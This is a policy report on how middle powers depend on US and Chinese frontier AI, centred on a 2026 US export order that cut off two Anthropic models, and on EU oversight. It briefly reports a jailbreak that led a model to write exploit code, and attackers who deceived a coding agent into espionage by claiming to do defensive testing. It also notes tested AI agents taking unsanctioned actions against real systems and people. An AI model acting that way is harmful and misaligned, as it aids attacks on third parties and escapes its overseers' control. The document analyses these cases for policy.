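# Middle Powers' Loss of AI Sovereignty: How It Could Lead to Unsafe Outcomes, and Which Investments Could Reduce the Risk

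## Countries without a frontier AI developer, and what they depend on

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability that exists at the time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Almost all frontier developers work in the United States or China. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, so most governments oversee banks, hospitals and public offices that increasingly run on software whose makers are subject to a foreign government. Those governments lack AI sovereignty, the ability to decide which AI a state uses, on what terms and under whose law, and to keep using it if a foreign supplier or government objects.

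### Middle powers and sovereignty

The countries with the most room to act are the middle powers, meaning countries or blocs with real economic and technical weight but no frontier developer of their own. The United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the European Union are the usual examples. *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, by the Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht, applies the term to most advanced economies other than the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a middle power by its position in the AI economy. It hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate at the point where a company creates a model, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models there. This definition includes Kenya and Nigeria, which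 a list of rich countries would leave out.

France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues estimate that neither company has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, the threshold they take from Californian law. One much larger training run by either company could give its country a frontier developer by this definition.

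Other authors choose labels that suit their arguments. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) call mid-sized economies "bridge powers" because they want them to pool their resources. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) divide the world into "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", all other countries, which are dependent to varying degrees. They worry that a producer state can withdraw access from allies as easily as from anyone else.

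Sovereignty is an even looser term. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank Chatham House, describes sovereign AI as what lets a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. Almost any national programme could meet that definition. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, uses the term for a mix of strategic, economic and cultural aims, and adds that no country can separate itself entirely from AI's global foundations. Georgetown University's CSET says policymakers have no language for partial sovereignty, although that is the only kind any country has built.

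Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, try to put the partial kind into a formula. They score a country between 0 and 1 on data (D), compute (C), control over models (M) and the fit of AI with local languages and values (N), and take a weighted sum:

S = aD + bC + cM + dN, with weights that add up to 1.

Each score rises with spending, but by less and less. Control over models has an extra term: M = 1 − e^(−kx) + θDC, capped at 1, where x is spending on models, k is how well the country turns money into capacity, and θ is how strongly data (D) and compute (C) reinforce each other. A country that pays for models while its data or compute lags gets little from the last term. The formula is useful for splitting a budget but is a poor guide to the effects of a cut-off. In a sum, a high score on data makes up for a low one on compute, but a real service stops when any one thing it needs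 is missing. Woodward and Rogoyski ask a better question for assessing a cut-off: which capabilities does a state control, at which layer, and at what cost?

### The layers of dependence

The bottom layer is chips. Training a model and running it to get answers (inference) both take compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Each company holds a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain that few can perform, so whoever controls it can deny others access.

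The United States government has the most power here, through export controls, which require government permission before goods, software or technology go to foreigners. In January 2025, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the outgoing Biden administration sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies received preferential access to chips, countries under arms embargo got almost nothing, and everyone else, including some allies, faced caps. The Trump administration rescinded the scheme in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, but the statute that authorized it remains in force. US controls also cover some chipmaking equipment that firms build abroad with American technology. The dependence is partly mutual, since American chip production needs lithography machines, memory and materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*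 (2026).

Most AI data centre capacity is American. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that as of May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent. Abecassis and colleagues add 5 per cent for the EU. These figures cover only known clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives them as shares of its own dataset, and Federal Reserve staff (2026), who work from Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

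Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported more recently, in October 2026, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, based on customs records and estimates of domestic production. The lower figure for China does not show that its share has fallen, because the earlier estimate counted clusters and this one tracks chips. Smuggling also makes any Chinese total uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of the country's compute through 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe now has roughly 5 per cent, down from 6 or 7 per cent in early 2025, though the fall may partly reflect different counting.

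Hosting a data centre does not guarantee a country access to it, because the owner decides whom it serves. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Any of them can refuse a customer, and the American government can order them to. National ownership of a data centre removes that risk but not the dependence on imported chips. Japan's Noetra project, which will train models for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Once installed, the chips will run without further permission, but replacing them will require an American export decision.

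The third layer is the trained model, a file of numerical parameters called weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the fifty top-ranked models all come from the United States and China. Cost explains much of this. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cost of the leading training run would rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the computing cluster it runs on would rise from $3 billion to over $20 billion.

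What a supplier can cut off depends on how it distributes the model. Anyone with enough compute can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can recall a copy already on a government's own machines. The developer can still restrict use through its licence (Meta's forbids most military uses of its Llama models), and the developer or its government can hold back the next version. The Chinese government could do this as readily as the US government. Customers of a closed model never hold the weights, so the supplier can cut off their access to the model they already use.

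They rent a service instead, and this fourth layer is the easiest to shut off. The developer or the cloud company hosting the model can refuse an account, and a government can force either to do so. In June 2026, a United States export-control order led the American developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer in the world. Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who consider this the first enforcement of export controls against a running model, rather than chips or weights. Without cutting off access, a supplier can still offer foreigners a weaker version or read the data they send. Singh and Sengupta describe a slower problem, in which each update changes a model's behaviour a little, until the system a ministry relies on behaves differently from the one it approved.

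The last dependency is the skill to test models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and a government that cannot run one has to take the developer's word. Nobody can cut off this skill by decree, but other countries can buy it away. Google acquired the British company DeepMind for around $500 million in 2014, and according to Chatham House, the sale started a steady movement of talent to the United States and out of British universities. There is still plenty of talent to draw on. Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the hundred most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Testing is also among the cheaper capabilities a state can own, at tens of millions of dollars a year by Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimate. But testers of a closed model need the developer to give them access, and few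 of these states can insist on it, since Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU that puts a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

### What national projects still rest on

Governments are responding to this dependence by funding AI projects. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a Sovereign AI Index of government-backed projects with an explicit national purpose and significant public funding. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, with data to June 2026, lists 184 projects. About 59 per cent build infrastructure, 32 per cent build or adapt models and 9 per cent assemble data. They span 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), but 40 per cent of those countries have only one project, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the money.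 The funding figures are uncertain because CNAS combines announced plans with money already spent.

More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have a declared American partner. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 used Llama. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between the first edition of the index in April 2026 and the August update. Some of that rise may reflect real independence and some may reflect undeclared partners, which CNAS cannot count.

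The word "sovereign" is applied to projects that give countries different degrees of control. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion Sovereign AI Cloud keeps sensitive government data inside the emirate, but Oracle, an American company, runs it on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. In South Korea, a consortium under SK Telecom trained A.X K1 from scratch and published the weights under a permissive licence. Training took about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. An American order could interrupt the Abu Dhabi service, whereas Korea would keep A.X K1 but could find a successor much harder to train. Both projects fit CNAS's conclusion that a national data centre moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

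### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues argue that these countries face a dilemma, and use it to make the case for a shared frontier lab. A state that adopts American or Chinese AI comes to depend on a supplier state that can copy the adopter's data, restrict its service, withhold the best capabilities, export the supplier's values inside the models and demand worse terms of trade. A state that holds back becomes weak as the leaders pull ahead in productivity, science and military operations.

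Some countries have already had their access to AI restricted, and access has already been used as a bargaining tool. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. The weakness of countries without a frontier developer is still mostly a forecast, and its extent depends on how far AI advances. Abecassis and colleagues themselves call predictions of superhuman AI within five to ten years highly uncertain.

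Governments have options beyond these two. They can buy from several suppliers, although Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* warns that in military systems this makes it less clear who is accountable, and that the suppliers are all in one or two countries. They can also run open-weight models on their own machines for sensitive work, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. American developers have an interest in keeping foreign customers, since a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad, but the June 2026 order showed that a government can override that interest.

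The choice between depending on foreign AI and building a weaker model is hardest where last year's model is not good enough. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined state can always cheaply build a model that is behind the frontier. Such a model may be good enough for translating documents or sorting security logs, but it may not be enough to defend against an attacker who has the newest one. Dependence affects safety most directly in this kind of defence. Leicht argues that middle powers' protection from AI-powered threats depends on access to top-tier defensive capabilities that foreigners own.

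### What counts as unsafe

Falling behind makes a country poorer, but that alone does not make it unsafe. Three kinds of outcome count as unsafe here, and economic loss matters when it makes one of them more likely.

Misuse is harm that someone causes intentionally with AI's help. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Accidents and loss of control are harms that nobody intended, including, at the extreme, systems that resist correction or shutdown. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during the institute's own tests. Conflict or coercion is harm between states, ranging from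 threats to withhold AI to war.

Dependence could lead to these harms by five routes:

- A supplier state withdraws access to a model that defenders rely on, while attackers keep theirs.
- Regulators fail to catch a dangerous fault because companies build and test the models abroad, beyond the regulators' legal reach or technical skill.
- Governments and firms that fear a cut-off switch to open-weight models, whose safeguards (the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks) a user can remove.
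- Armed forces come to depend on foreign AI that they cannot inspect, correct or be sure of keeping in a crisis.
- A state that expects to fall permanently behind gives in to coercion, or resorts to sabotage or force while it still can.

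## The US order that cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 order to Anthropic is the best-documented case of a supplier state withdrawing AI from other countries. It kept the company's two newest models switched off for nineteen days, and it showed that a government can withdraw AI from its allies at short notice. There is much less evidence on whether the order made anyone less safe.

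### Who had access before the order

By then, other governments had been asking for Anthropic's strongest model for two months. In early April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Attackers would want the same skill, so Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair widely used software before attackers had equally good tools. The Decoder counted twelve American technology companies in the inner circle, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name.

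Anthropic briefed senior US federal officials before the announcement, and the National Security Agency obtained access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. European agencies had far less contact. Of the eight national cyber agencies whose officials spoke to Politico, only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

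Banks and their supervisors pressed hardest for access to Mythos. On 21 April the Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, argued that all relevant institutions should have the technology, partly to avoid distorting competition, as Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported. The same day, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) described a plan to give European banks access. But in May Anthropic was still refusing EU regulators access, according to Semafor, while OpenAI promised the EU its latest model. Three Japanese banks reportedly got Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. At the end of May, European Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access, as Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)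 reported.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. Many run power, water, healthcare or communications systems. For most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists fourteen of the countries, all friendly to the United States, including Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

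Most of these foreign institutions had therefore waited about eight weeks longer than the first American partners. The delay was more than twice as long as the June shutdown, and it resulted from a private company's choice of whom to admit first.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that could help an attack on software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set these classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a dangerous request would have to look very innocent to get through.

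Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report alarmed the administration. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the order, an administration official said that officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

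Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and it required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses such letters to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. The bureau had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

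The order extended to foreigners living in the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, such as Canada for a Canadian engineer in Seattle. The rule exempts citizens and lawful permanent residents, but it covered some of Anthropic's researchers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that this might have barred the people Anthropic needed to repair the fault.

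Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners inside the United States. Many requests also involve no individual login, because companies build the models into internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that under the order, an American firm might export a model merely because a foreign employee used one of these tools. Within hours of the order, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

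This inability probably helped foreign users, because American customers lost the models too. Several news outlets attributed the later reversal partly to complaints from industry, although The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that this is analysis, not an official explanation. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals. If developers learn to do the same, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and American customers would have much less reason to object.

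### Doubts about the legal basis

Commerce cited two powers in the letter. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these powers against all foreigners regardless of country or purpose.

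The harder legal question is whether someone who sends a question to a model and reads the reply has received an export, since the model's weights never leave the developer's servers. The export bureau said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

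Commerce could reply that access amounts to release, because a rival can train its own model on the answers to a huge number of questions, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this, because engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the machine-readable version that customers receive, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 produce might fit that description. But he adds that a ban on all foreign access would need a further justification, that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block such outputs.

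An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A foreign hospital or ministry could not rely on an American court to restore a service that quickly, however weak the government's legal position. It probably could not claim against the supplier either. Woodward and Rogoyski note that contracts usually offer no remedy, because a legally required withdrawal is not a failure by the provider.

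### The exemptions, the reversal and GPT-5.6

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but kept the controls on Fable 5. The partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so the first defenders to regain access to Mythos 5, the stronger model, were in the United States. The foreign institutions that Anthropic had admitted to Glasswing earlier that month had to wait.

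On 30 June Lutnick informed Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The company had agreed to tell the US government about malicious use, to search for security weaknesses and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models. It had also trained a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back more slowly, and as of 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the remaining American and foreign partners.

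Anthropic also promised designated US government partners earlier access to new models and their safeguards, but made no equivalent promise to allies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards alongside American officials in the weeks before the launch, but British users still lost access to the model.

The government treated OpenAI similarly but less severely. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI, which had already been showing the model to officials for a month, complied and launched it on 26 June with about 20 approved companies. In a public statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases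 powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI objected that the arrangement kept its best tools from cyber defenders and global partners, among others, and said it should not become the default. The government dropped the limits after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, and the model went on general release the next day.

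Allies have more reason to object to the Anthropic order than to the OpenAI request. The request had no licence requirement behind it and came under a review process that an executive order of 2 June had made voluntary. The resulting limit applied to nearly all customers, including American ones, and lasted thirteen days. An ally has little ground to complain if an American regulator holds back a new model from everyone while it runs tests. The Anthropic order took away a model already on sale, based on users' nationality.

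### Reactions in allied countries

Politicians abroad treated the shutdown as proof of a danger they had discussed for years. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national defence. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that a foreign power might switch off overnight (Woodward and Rogoyski).

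Most of the proposed remedies were industrial. Many politicians looked to Mistral. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK, and one proposal made in response to the order was for a $500 billion shared lab. On 3 June, nine days before the letter, the European Commission had published a sovereignty package that aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade and a tripling of data centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. Under the proposed rules, only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard.

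Sandra Wachter, who teaches technology regulation at Oxford, was less sure that Europe should race to catch up. She told Nolan that closing a capability gap of only a few percentage points may not justify the cost, and that Europe would do better with smaller, more efficient models and with alliances.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation. The United States long degraded the civilian GPS signal, and even after stopping in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The comparison explains the politics well, but a European frontier model would have to keep up with competitors who spend more each year, while Galileo does not need to outperform GPS every year. Building a European model could therefore cost far more and achieve less.

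### What frontier models do for attackers and defenders

The safety argument depends on AI changing what attackers can do. The main real-world case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The operators falsely told the company's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing, and people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of intrusions succeeded. The tools were ordinary and largely open source, and the agent sometimes invented results, so humans had to check its claims. The campaign was new in the volume of activity that a few people could manage.

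Tests show that AI models have quickly become better at cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski relay figures that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March 2026 on a simulated attack against a company network. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress on it. By early 2026, the best one completed more than half of the steps, nearly six times as many, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model completed the whole attack, and the models were noisy, which made them fairly easy to detect.

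Mythos Preview overtook those results almost immediately. AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. AISI found that a later version finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. By July, Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had finished in one of ten. The simulated networks are weakly defended, so these results show only what a model can do without active defenders.

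Defenders use the same abilities to read code, follow a flaw from one system into another and write a fix. Anthropic says Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the programme's first weeks. A smaller trial, described in the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, is more informative for a middle power. Teams from nine government organisations used frontier models for a month to scan code that their departments had already published. They recorded 407 findings, some of them already known, and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding, not counting the staff who checked them. A few were flaws that would have let an outsider run programs on government systems. The teams fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited one.

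A state can end up facing AI-assisted attackers without the best AI for defence because attackers and defenders get their tools in different ways. A hospital or ministry needs a lawful contract with a supplier it can name, and it loses the service as soon as the supplier's government forbids it. An attacker can lie about its purpose, as the 2025 group did, or run an open-weight model. A hostile state may also have its own frontier developers, which an American order does not cover. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a state whose access another government has cut off is in much the same position as under-resourced organisations, which have been found to face stronger attackers while being unable to adopt AI defences themselves.

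In June 2026 the mismatch was only partial. Anthropic's global shutdown took Fable 5 away from attackers as well as defenders, and by the company's account no other model matched Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting flaws, so defenders who lost it did not yet face attackers with an equivalent model. That protection was temporary. On 2 June Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models of that class within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Until then, defenders can repair their systems with a better tool than attackers have, and a nineteen-day loss of access uses up between 5 and 10 per cent of that time.

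### Whether the shutdown caused any harm

No account by Anthropic, its critics, the lawyers or the press identifies an attack that succeeded because a defender had lost access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski, who argue that the dependence is dangerous, report that some businesses had to stop work mid-task. CEPA, a think tank, judges that the order ended up hurting cyber defenders. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, from keepingpacenews, summarises an open letter in which security experts made a similar complaint, but neither CEPA nor the letter cites an intrusion.

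This absence is limited evidence, since victims of espionage often find out late, and attribution would be hard even then. But the damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the order arrived, too short a time for a foreign hospital to come to depend on it. Its classifiers also blocked most requests to look for vulnerabilities, so a security team would have wanted Mythos 5 instead, which few organisations had.

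Older models stayed available throughout. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, says that access to all its other models was unaffected. This appears to include Mythos Preview, which Glasswing partners had been using since April, although the statement does not name it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still on sale. In the British government trial, frontier and near-frontier models scanned code about equally well, and the organisers concluded that how teams used a model mattered more than which one they had. The Next Web also reports a demonstration in which eight much smaller models detected a flaw that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery.

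Models that are nearly equal at scanning code can still differ at other tasks. In AISI's simulated attack, the later Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as GPT-5.5, a difference that a defender rehearsing a full intrusion against its own network would notice. The gap also grows the longer a country is cut off. AISI has found that frontier capabilities double about every four months, compared with every eight months previously, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. If that rate held, a country held eight months behind would face attackers with four times the measured capability of its own tools, and a country cut off for nineteen days would fall behind by roughly a tenth.

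### The order as a safety measure

The administration justified the order as protection against the kind of misuse that worries middle powers. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak gave access to something that worked as a cyber weapon, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. One report, based on anonymous sources, tied the decision to fears that a China-linked group would use the exploit. On this account, the order made foreign users safer, though they lost access to a chatbot for three weeks.

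Anthropic disputes the facts behind the order. It found that older and weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. It also reports that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in these findings, but other laboratories can check the model comparisons by running the same prompts. If Anthropic is right, the order did very little to hinder attackers, who could get the same help from other models.

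The order was also poorly suited to the stated danger. A jailbreak works for any user, so a ban on foreigners would still leave American criminals free to use it. Anthropic cut off everyone only because it could not tell foreign users from American ones. A safety regulator would more likely have ordered a recall for all users until the fault was fixed, and published its reasons.

Still, many people who worry about AI want governments to be able to stop a dangerous model quickly. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power, with third-party assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions. The problem for other countries is that they have no part in the decision. Commerce published no criteria, gave allies no notice and at first made no exceptions for them. A government such as Canada's or Japan's had no way to show that its power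 grid operators needed the model more than they feared the jailbreak.

### Basic security and the backlog of repairs

Even a permanent loss of access might matter less than the June reactions implied, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. The 2025 campaign also relied on familiar weaknesses. Middle powers can pay to fix these without anyone's permission. The British government advises businesses to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, and New Zealand's NCSC calls effective security controls the best line of defence.

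Repairs have also fallen far behind discovery. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck was now in verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. In November 2026, five months after the shutdown, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported a count of the company's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. It found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4 per cent. An organisation with a long list of unrepaired flaws gains little from a model that finds more, so losing the model for three weeks does it little harm.

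Access to the models still matters despite the backlog. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write repairs as well as find flaws, and to check new software before release, so a long cut-off would further slow repairs, which are already too slow. Until a maintainer fixes a reported flaw, any attacker whose own model finds it can still exploit it. Losing access would hurt defenders abroad most if it lasted for months while attackers' models kept improving. Staff who can test and install repairs would reduce that harm whichever model they had.

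## European oversight of models built and tested abroad

The EU has gone further than any other middle power in trying to supervise frontier models that foreign companies build. It has a binding law, an office to enforce it and, since August 2026, the power to fine developers and restrict their models in Europe. The limits of that power became clear the same summer, when models that American companies were testing got into other organisations' computers, which a model can do without being on sale in Europe.

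### What the AI Act and the Code of Practice require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats general-purpose models as a separate class, defined as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Their providers must all keep documentation for regulators and for firms that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The rules also cover companies outside the EU if they supply the European market or if organisations in the EU use their systems' output.

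Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold that Schwab and colleagues use to define frontier developers. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these providers must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, models that escape human control, manipulation of the public, violations of fundamental rights, and disasters involving nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological material. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a reporting template and does not treat filing a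 report as an admission of wrongdoing.

The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. A voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by experts including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets out practical steps in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. A company that refuses has the same legal duties but must prove compliance by other means. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Elon Musk's X accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

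### What the AI Office can do

The duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that until then the AI Office could engage with companies informally but could not compel them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers now in force: demanding documents and information (Article 91), evaluating a model and obtaining access to it for that purpose (Article 92), ordering corrective measures (Article 93) and imposing fines (Article 101). According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict access to a model.

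The Office first used these powers on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release to developers of some of the world's most advanced models, among others. It sent separate requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

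The staff is small for this task. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, although Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the Office. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* also describes a complaints tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a way for firms that build on a model to report its provider. The whistleblower channel could matter most, because only people inside a company see how it trains and tests its models.

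### Whether the AI Office could examine Mythos

European officials had wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos since April, but the AI Office had no power to demand access until 2 August. That spring, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier promised that once the power took effect, the EU would ensure it got access "if needed", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic had just declined to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

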